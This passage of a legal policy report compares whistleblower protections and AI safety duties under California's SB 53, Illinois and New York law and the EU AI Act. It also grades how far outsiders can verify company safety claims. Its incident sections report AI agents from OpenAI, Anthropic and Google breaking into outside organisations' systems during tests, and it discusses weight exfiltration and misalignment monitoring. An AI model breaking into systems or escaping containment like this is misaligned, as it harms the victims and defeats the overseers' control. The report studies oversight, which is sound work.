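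Protection for reports of danger is limited by the high thresholds in the definition of catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. The wording may also exclude a purely financial disaster, such as a $2 billion theft, which can be a catastrophic risk under the Act but doesn't obviously endanger anyone's health or safety.

An employee with good reason to expect a catastrophe can report the danger before any harm occurs. Some critics have described the protection as narrower than this. San Francisco Public Press reported that the law mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt, and Luskin (2025) made a similar objection in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Both seem to treat the list of critical safety incidents as a list of what employees may report, but the chapter uses it only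 to define which employees it covers. Still, employees may find it very hard to judge whether a novel risk threatens 51 people or 40, and may stay silent rather than risk their careers.

### Where a report may go

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The law doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators among the protected recipients, and it doesn't expressly protect going public, even when danger is imminent.

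"Federal authority" is undefined, and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress. The institute also questions what would happen after an employee reported a danger, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and no federal agency has established jurisdiction over these risks.

Large frontier developers must offer an internal channel that covered employees can use to report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, which makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. It must leave out any officer or director accused in the report.

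Employees need only good faith to use the reporting channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them. The chapter doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify who wrote a report, which may be easy when few people knew the facts.

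Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges. Developers may not use a contract or policy to prevent a protected report, so a confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop a covered employee from taking evidence of a violation to the Attorney General.

### What an employee can do about retaliation

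A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show that a protected report was more likely than not "a contributing factor" in the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This demanding standard helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

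The employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could halt a dismissal while the case continues. The court needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and must consider whether the company's conduct is discouraging other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

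A court may award legal fees to an employee who wins. It is less clear whether the court may also award damages. Greenberg Traurig and the Institute for Law & AI think it may, but Luskin objects that the chapter doesn't mention compensatory damages, punitive damages or back pay. The chapter does preserve remedies available under other laws, so employees can probably still seek some of these that way. Luskin also notes that SB 53 permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration, while a proposed federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would void such agreements.

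### What other staff can rely on

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code gives some protection to employees in every industry. If an employee reasonably believes that something violates the law, an employer may not retaliate against them for reporting it to a government agency, a person with authority over them, a colleague who can investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry.

SB 53 made this older statute much more useful at AI companies. Before 2026, an engineer who discovered that a company had ignored its own safety framework might have had no legal violation to report. Now a large developer that does this breaks the law, and any employee can report it. A marketing employee could also report a safety claim they knew to be false. SB 53 expressly preserves these rights for employees who aren't covered by its own whistleblower protections. But section 1102.5 doesn't protect a warning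 about a danger that breaks no law, so an engineer outside the safety team may have to identify a violation before speaking up.

Illinois copied most of California's rules for covered employees and also lets them report to its emergency management agency. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* leaves out California's clauses on the burden of proof, injunctions and legal fees, and bars private lawsuits over violations of the Act. Covered employees may therefore find it difficult to enforce the Illinois rules on their own.

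The same legislation also makes a change to Illinois's general Whistleblower Act that may matter more. From January 2027, no employer may retaliate against any employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the Illinois AI law. Neighbouring clauses specify who must receive the disclosure, such as a government agency or a supervisor, but the new clause doesn't. Read literally, it could protect an employee who reports a violation to a newspaper, though a court might not go that far. A court might also protect only employees who report an actual violation, because the neighbouring clauses cover a "good faith belief" that the employer broke the law and the new clause doesn't use those words.

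Illinois's existing law protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and sets no minimum number of deaths. The new Act seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports from public records requests if they are "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision. None of the ten sections in the New York State Senate text concerns employees. Cooley confirms that the March 2026 amendment deleted a section that had protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general.

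Section 740 of New York's Labor Law still protects workers, and in some ways it is broader than SB 53. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* defines "employee" to include former employees and individual independent contractors. Section 740 protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a danger to one person can be enough. With the deleted section, New York mainly lost rules specific to AI. It has no equivalent of California's anonymous channel with monthly updates.

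Connecticut has also copied California's model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The state's ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, and large developers there must have anonymous reporting channels by January 2027.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, former workers, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It also protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger to the public is imminent. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so it may offer little protection to a researcher whose employment contract is under California law.

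| | Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | Dangers from catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, people with authority over them, covered colleagues who can investigate |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | Violations of law | Government agencies, people with authority over them, colleagues who can investigate, public inquiries |
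| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Any employee | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Government agencies, public proceedings, supervisors, officers and directors; no list for violations of the AI law |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to the public | Supervisors and public bodies |
| EU directive | Workers, former workers, contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

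### The late amendments

San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, legislators limited the protection to covered employees. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes.

Several early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called the narrower scope concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. Rosenberg overstates the legal test, but the complaint about who qualifies for protection is stronger. The newspaper found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees and don't require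 any particular scale of harm.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's co-sponsors, defended the compromise, saying the sponsors wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' fears about trade secrets and bad publicity. He argued that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use the law unfairly against their employers. Senator Scott Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. Laws covering other industries had protected such reports for years, though California's general whistleblower statute does not.

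Gandhi's concern about secrets is a good reason to limit who can receive reports, but a weaker reason to limit who can make them. A contractor who tells the Attorney General about a danger doesn't reveal anything to competitors or the press. Protecting more workers would probably cost companies money by leading to more lawsuits over dismissals, including some without merit. But contractors and engineers outside the safety team may see problems that covered employees miss.

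### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside researchers who studied it, from METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research.

The three gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and in posts on X. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), each reported being given a different reason for the firing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. Balesni wrote that the company said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual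 property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and said he believed the company had punished the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter warned that the dismissals were discouraging open disagreement about safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The letter also said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

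OpenAI rejected this account. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

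### Did SB 53 protect their communications with METR?

METR is not a permitted recipient under SB 53 or section 1102.5. OpenAI had given METR's researchers access to study the break-in, but they were still not government officials, Korbak's superiors or OpenAI employees. Neither statute therefore seems to protect messages sent only to METR, whatever they contained.

The legal position would be different if any of the three had also raised their concerns with someone on the list, whether a manager, a colleague with the power to investigate, or the Attorney General, who had announced an investigation of the break-in. NPR reported that the three accused OpenAI of punishing them either for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders. Speaking out to a manager could be protected, so a court would need to know what each of them said, to whom, and when.

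Protection would also depend on what the information showed. Evidence that OpenAI had broken its own framework would qualify, but a technical discussion of agents' logs or a general argument for monitoring AI systems probably wouldn't. California's emergency office concluded that the break-in didn't have to be reported, which weakens any claim that OpenAI unlawfully failed to report it. But an employee needs only reasonable cause to suspect a violation, and people inside the investigation may have known things that the state didn't.

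Korbak and Balesni have a good case that they were covered employees if investigating incidents was part of their jobs. Wang also worked on safety or alignment, but whether she was covered would depend on her exact duties. If a court decided that one of them wasn't covered, section 1102.5 would still protect a report of a legal violation to a listed recipient.

If an employee's protected report contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. Useful evidence would include the findings of its investigation, its written rules on sharing information with METR, and its treatment of other employees who broke the same rules. IT records could show whether Wang had asked for access to the inbox to be removed. If Korbak's managers had approved what he shared, OpenAI's explanation for firing him would look much weaker.

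Even if the researchers disproved OpenAI's explanation and showed that it fired them for working too closely with METR, they could still lose under SB 53, because that work may not count as a protected report. They might then have to rely on California's common-law rule against dismissals that violate public policy, which Luskin considers a significant protection for AI employees. After January 2027, an Illinois employee in the same position could at least argue that the state's new clause protects the good-faith disclosure of a violation to an outside evaluator, because the clause doesn't specify who must receive the report.

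## What does the European Union require that the American laws do not?

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand a company's documents and test the model itself. An official in California who doubts a company's account of its safety work usually has to wait for an employee, a victim or a journalist to come forward. Companies also routinely send the AI Office far more information, though they have to publish very little of it.

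### Which models pose systemic risk

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the most capable general-purpose models (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*). It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is much broader than catastrophic risk in the state laws because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

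The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but a company can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities don't justify the label (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists (Steptoe, *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*). The American laws include no such power, so a model that was trained with little compute but turned out to be dangerous could fall under the European duties and escape the American ones.

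### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* lists four duties. The company must keep technical documentation, including test results, and provide it to the AI Office on request. It must also give information about the model to firms that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. None of the three state laws requires such a summary. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

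Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A company can meet its main obligation under SB 53 by following a weak framework, but Article 55 requires it to address systemic risks even if its framework omits them.

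### Who signed the Code of Practice

These articles are short, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how a company can satisfy them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the first to sign, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

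Meta must still meet every duty in the Act. A company that hasn't signed the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. Signing offers limited protection, because the Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A future European technical standard would give companies more certainty, because a company that met the standard would be presumed to meet the duties it covers.

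### A framework with some minimum standards

Like SB 53, the Code requires a safety framework, but it also sets some standards for what the framework must contain. The main risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out. For each risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far.

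A signatory must also decide whether the risks from a model are acceptable, with a safety margin for flaws in its tests and safeguards. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they are. None of the state laws contains this requirement. The company still sets its own risk tiers and defines "acceptable" itself, which weakens the requirement, but it has to justify those choices to a regulator that can test the model and disagree.

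At least once a year, the company must assess whether it has followed its framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them. SB 53 requires a yearly review but no list of lapses. The company must also give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it.

### The model report

A signatory must send the AI Office a model report by the time it places a model on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can have up to 15 more business days, provided it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

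The report must contain all test results that help explain the model's systemic risks. It must also describe how the company ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's best performance, and how the scores compare with those of humans. The company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. It must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

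The AI Office should therefore receive much of what Reed and colleagues found missing from companies' public reports in 2025, such as example questions and full accounts of elicitation.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which serves both regimes, contains a promise that closely follows the Code's wording of the condition about failed justifications. SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with that framework, so California's attorney general could enforce the promise.

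The model report also covers some internal use. It must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and the techniques it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. For its most capable models, a company must update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the company will release a more capable one within a month, or the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed. But the first report is due only when the model goes on the market, so California's quarterly summaries may be the only regular filing for a model that a company uses only internally.

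### Outside evaluators

The Code requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions, whereas SB 53 only requires a large developer to disclose any outside involvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the exceptions. A signatory may skip outside evaluation if the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. In either case, it must justify the omission in its model report.

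The second exception could come to cover many cases, because few organisations have the expertise and a company that offered too little time or money might find nobody willing to do the work. Evaluators are also supposed to get adequate access, for example to the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and to a version with the fewest safeguards, but the Code doesn't specify what is adequate for a particular test.

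After release, a signatory must still give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its model, with the same exception for comparably safe models. It may not retaliate against them legally or technically for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules. Its disclosure policy can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These protections do not cover an employee whom the company dismisses for talking to the evaluators.

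### Deadlines for serious incidents

Samwald and colleagues set four deadlines for an initial report, except in exceptional circumstances. Each runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out;
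- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. California asks for a short description and makes later updates optional.

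The second deadline fills two large gaps in SB 53. Companies must report a theft of weights or a serious cyberattack by their own agents even if no one has been hurt. If the Code applied to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would have had until about 25 July to report it, five days after it linked the attack to its agents. The victim can be the company itself, so the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software service in June might also have counted, if it was serious enough.

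Under the Code, a near miss can require a company to review its framework or update its model report. Incident reports should include data on any related near misses, but the Code doesn't require a separate report for every near miss.

### What reaches the public

The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company first decides whether publication is necessary. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose release would weaken its safeguards, and it only has to describe the results at a high level. It doesn't have to publish anything about a model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed. SB 53 has no such exceptions.

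| | AI Office receives | European public receives | California's emergency office receives | Californian public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text without redactions | A summary, if necessary | Nothing beyond the published version | The framework, with any redactions explained as far as possible |
| Test results for a new model | All relevant results, methods and samples | A high-level summary, if necessary | Nothing beyond the published report | Summaries of assessments and results |
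| Internal use | A description in the model report | Nothing specific | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Nothing |
| Incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, then a root-cause analysis | No duty to publish | A short report within 15 days | Anonymised yearly information from 2027 |

A company can reasonably refuse to publish a test question that would help someone make a pathogen, but it has less reason to withhold the question from the EU's AI Office, which must keep it confidential. However, this confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the AI Office has understood what it received. OpenAI's o3 report gave a misleading impression of the model's virology skills, and anyone could see this by comparing the report with SecureBio's later results. If a similar flaw appeared only in a confidential model report, AI Office staff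 would have to spot it themselves.

The two systems partly compensate for each other. California requires the leading American companies to publish their frameworks, which Europeans can then read, and the AI Office can ask for the evidence behind those frameworks.

### Powers to check what companies say

The AI Office's first tool is a request for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

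If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. *Article 92* lets the Office appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to receive the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so the company can't see which weaknesses they are looking for. When it chooses experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies during at least the previous 12 months. That makes sense,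 but it may rule out some of the people who know these models best, since many of them gained their experience by testing models for the companies.

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to act on what it finds. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk, or have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can block a model's release before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence on its face shows a breach of the Act. No office under the three state laws has a comparable power.

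How useful these powers are depends on the staff who exercise them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began. That is a small team to supervise every leading developer in the world, but far larger than the two positions that the California governor's budget proposed for the emergency office's work on SB 53.

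### What has applied since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on new general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 caused some confusion about these dates because they postponed another part of the Act. They moved the start of the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They didn't withdraw any duty already in force, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out, so the duties on general-purpose models still apply. The detailed rules on access to models and on formal proceedings took effect on 10 August, about a week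 after the powers themselves.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

These powers were first used within weeks. On 9 October 2026 the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the panel that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models worldwide. In a speech five days later, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

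Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. California's emergency office, by contrast, had concluded that the Hugging Face break-in didn't require a report.

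On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter said the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. The German website that Reuters linked to OpenAI's agents might be one.

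A formal investigation would start the procedure that can lead to a fine, which Stanciuc puts at up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. It wouldn't give the Commission new ways to inspect a model, because the Commission can already demand documents and access.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that on 18 September Google disclosed a similar incident, in which a Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Bloomberg's report covered only OpenAI and Anthropic.

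### Does the Act apply to a model still in testing?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't cover what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts research and development before release from the entire Act, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and OpenAI never meant to release one of the two models involved. Several lawyers have argued that the Commission therefore has no authority over the incidents.

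The Commission could reply that Article 55 lists a model's "development" as a source of the systemic risks that companies must reduce, separately from its sale and use (RGPD, *Article 55*). If the duty began only at release, the word "development" would have little purpose. The Code also requires signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code can't extend the Act, and companies could argue that "development" refers to how a company built a model that it later sold.

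The answer may also differ between models. The exemption covers activity before a model reaches the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the break-in, was already on sale in Europe when the tests took place, OpenAI could hardly use the exemption for it.

Article 2(8)'s exception for testing in real-world conditions probably doesn't help the Commission much, even though the agents reached the real world. In the Act, that phrase refers to planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and the escapes were unplanned.

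The Act may cover a model that a company uses internally for everyday work, even if the model was exempt while the company was testing it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), citing one of the Act's explanatory recitals, says that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are excepted, but not for models with systemic risk. A company whose staff in Europe used an unreleased frontier model for their daily work might therefore owe the full duties. The Act would be harder to apply if the model were used at an office in San Francisco.

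The Commission may have more success examining the companies' other models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, and both signed a Code that commits them to reconsidering their risk assessments after near misses with similar models. The Commission could ask whether each company did so after its agents first got out, without proving that the Act covered the test itself. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but whether they do still depends on how far the exemption extends.

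The Commission may never have to decide whether the Act applies to models before release. If OpenAI and Anthropic offered to improve how they contain their models, the Commission could use Article 93 to make those promises binding and declare that it had no further grounds for action. That could make testing safer at the two companies fairly quickly, but other developers still wouldn't know whether the Act covers their unreleased models.

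## Which disclosures can an outsider check?

The European Commission can demand a company's documents and test its models, but researchers, journalists and advocacy groups can only compare the company's disclosures with its other publications, the behaviour of its released models and whatever insiders or victims reveal.

### Four grades of evidence

Disclosures fall into four grades, according to what it would take to check them:

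- Public pages: anyone can settle the matter by reading published documents. This works for whether a framework or release report exists, when it appeared and which topics it covers.
- Model testing: anyone who can use the released model can gather evidence about some of its capabilities and safeguards.
- Inside access: only someone with access to the company's records, systems or staff can tell. This grade includes weight security, governance, internal use, unreported incidents and whether tests ran as described. For everyone else, the company's statement is a self-report.
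- Too vague: the wording is so loose that even someone with full access couldn't call the statement true or false.

The table applies these grades to the main duties. It leaves out the Illinois audit, which is itself a way of checking.

| Duty | Grade | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on the required topics | Public pages | The framework | Everyone |
| Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Public pages, if the text changed | Old and new versions | Everyone, if somebody saved the old one |
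| Review the framework every year | Inside access, if the review changes nothing | Records of the review | The company |
| Keep precise promises in the framework | Mostly inside access | Test logs, approvals, security records | The company |
| Keep promises of "appropriate" safeguards or "acceptable" risk | Too vague, unless the company defines the terms | A definition, then records | The company |
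| Publish basic facts about a new model on time | Public pages | The release report and release date | Everyone |
| Summarise risk assessments and results | Public pages for whether a summary exists; model testing for some results; inside access for how the tests ran | The report, the model and the raw test records | Everyone has the report, customers have the model, the company has the records |
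| Describe and justify redactions | Public pages for the explanation; inside access for whether it is sound | The unredacted text | The company |
| Protect model weights as promised | Inside access | Access logs, results of security tests | The company |
| File summaries of risks from internal use | Inside access | The filing and the assessment behind it | The state office has the filing, the company has both |
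| Report critical safety incidents | Inside access | Agents' logs, monitoring alerts | The company, and sometimes a victim |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Depends on the statement | Whatever the statement describes | Varies |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel and don't retaliate | Inside access | Messages, personnel records | The company and the employees involved |
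| File an ownership statement (New York and Illinois, from 2027) | Public pages for who has filed | The official list | Everyone |
| Send the AI Office a full framework and model report (EU Code) | Inside access | Both documents | The company and the AI Office |

Outsiders can check compliance with nearly all the duties to publish something. For example, a journalist could have found that Google's model card was late in 2025 just by checking the dates. Checking compliance with the duties that bear most directly on danger mostly requires inside access.

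Even people with inside access can miss incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across another set of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, which happened in January 2026.

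Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. The company had held evidence of the break-in for roughly seven months without knowing it. An outsider could not have found that evidence by reading every public document and testing every released model. The finding that no other case was as serious is also self-reported, and it depends partly on how well Claude recognises misbehaviour by other Claude models.

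### Is the model covered?

An outsider who suspects a violation first has to know whether the law applies to the model. All three state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A common estimate of the computing power used in training is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to change the parameters.

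Suppose a model has 10^12 active parameters and its developer trains it on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% below the threshold. If the developer then spends another 2 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Customers might notice that the model had improved, but they couldn't tell that its training compute had passed the threshold.

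Small errors matter this close to California's threshold. If an outsider's guesses for N and D could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure for the first stage of training could be anywhere from 2.25 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the outsider could be confident that the EU presumes systemic risk but couldn't tell whether California's law applies.

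Companies rarely publish these inputs. The training section of Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the company's data sources and web crawler but gives no parameter count, token count or compute figure. The equivalent section for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra omits the same three numbers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, lists the parameter count, architecture and training data of the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

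Companies sometimes reveal indirectly whether they consider a model covered. Anthropic says it assessed Mythos 5.1 under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53 and the EU's Code, so it evidently treats the model as covered. Coverage is less certain for cheaper models, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, and for developers that would prefer not to be covered. The revenue test is easier to check for publicly listed companies, which publish audited accounts, than for private ones.

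*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must take into account their "external verifiability", aiming for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. It must also aim for definitions that are simple and that let developers know early, if possible before training starts, whether the law will apply to them.

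The current threshold does poorly on all of these aims. Because later training counts toward the threshold, even the developer may not know at the start whether a model will exceed it. The department can only make recommendations to the Legislature. According to Ziosi and co-authors, California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover.

A modest fix would be to require each release report to state whether the model exceeds 10^26 operations. A yes or no would reveal very little to competitors. It would still be a self-report, but employees would have a definite statement to contradict if it were false.

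### Ten claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI opens its system card for GPT-6 Astra with a numbered list of the most important things to know about the model's safety. The table lists the first ten factual claims from that list, shortened and in order, with a grade for each. "Sol" is GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

| | Claim | Grade | Reason |
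|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability | Inside access | The public version blocks functions such as writing exploits |
| 2 | OpenAI greatly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking by the model | Model testing, in part | Anyone can try forbidden requests, but only OpenAI can see its monitoring |
| 3 | It secured internal work on Astra with isolation, encryption, monitoring and an alignment test that can block internal use | Inside access | The evidence is in OpenAI's systems |
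| 4 | Astra resists jailbreaks much better than Sol | Model testing, in part | Outsiders can attack both models, but only with production safeguards on |
| 5 | Astra can become more cautious with users flagged as high-risk | Inside access | Users don't know whether OpenAI has flagged them |
| 6 | OpenAI retried old jailbreaks and ran new automated attacks | Inside access | Only test logs can show this |
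| 7 | Astra is better aligned than Sol | Too vague | No agreed measure of overall alignment exists |
| 8 | On new tests, Astra is better at respecting security boundaries and the limits of its task | Model testing, in part | Outsiders can build similar tests but can't confirm OpenAI's scores |
| 9 | In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol | Inside access | OpenAI holds the tasks and runs the flagging system |
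| 10 | OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra with tools for signs of misalignment | Inside access | A user might notice one intervention but can't tell whether monitoring is complete |

Six of the claims need inside access to check, outsiders can partly test three, and one is too vague to check. Reading public pages isn't enough to settle any of them. Some of these grades are debatable. For example, a strict reader might also call the second claim too vague, because OpenAI doesn't say how much stronger protections must be to count as "significantly" stronger.

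A precise claim isn't necessarily easier to check. The result from 54,000 coding tasks is the most precise of the ten, but an outsider has no way to check it.

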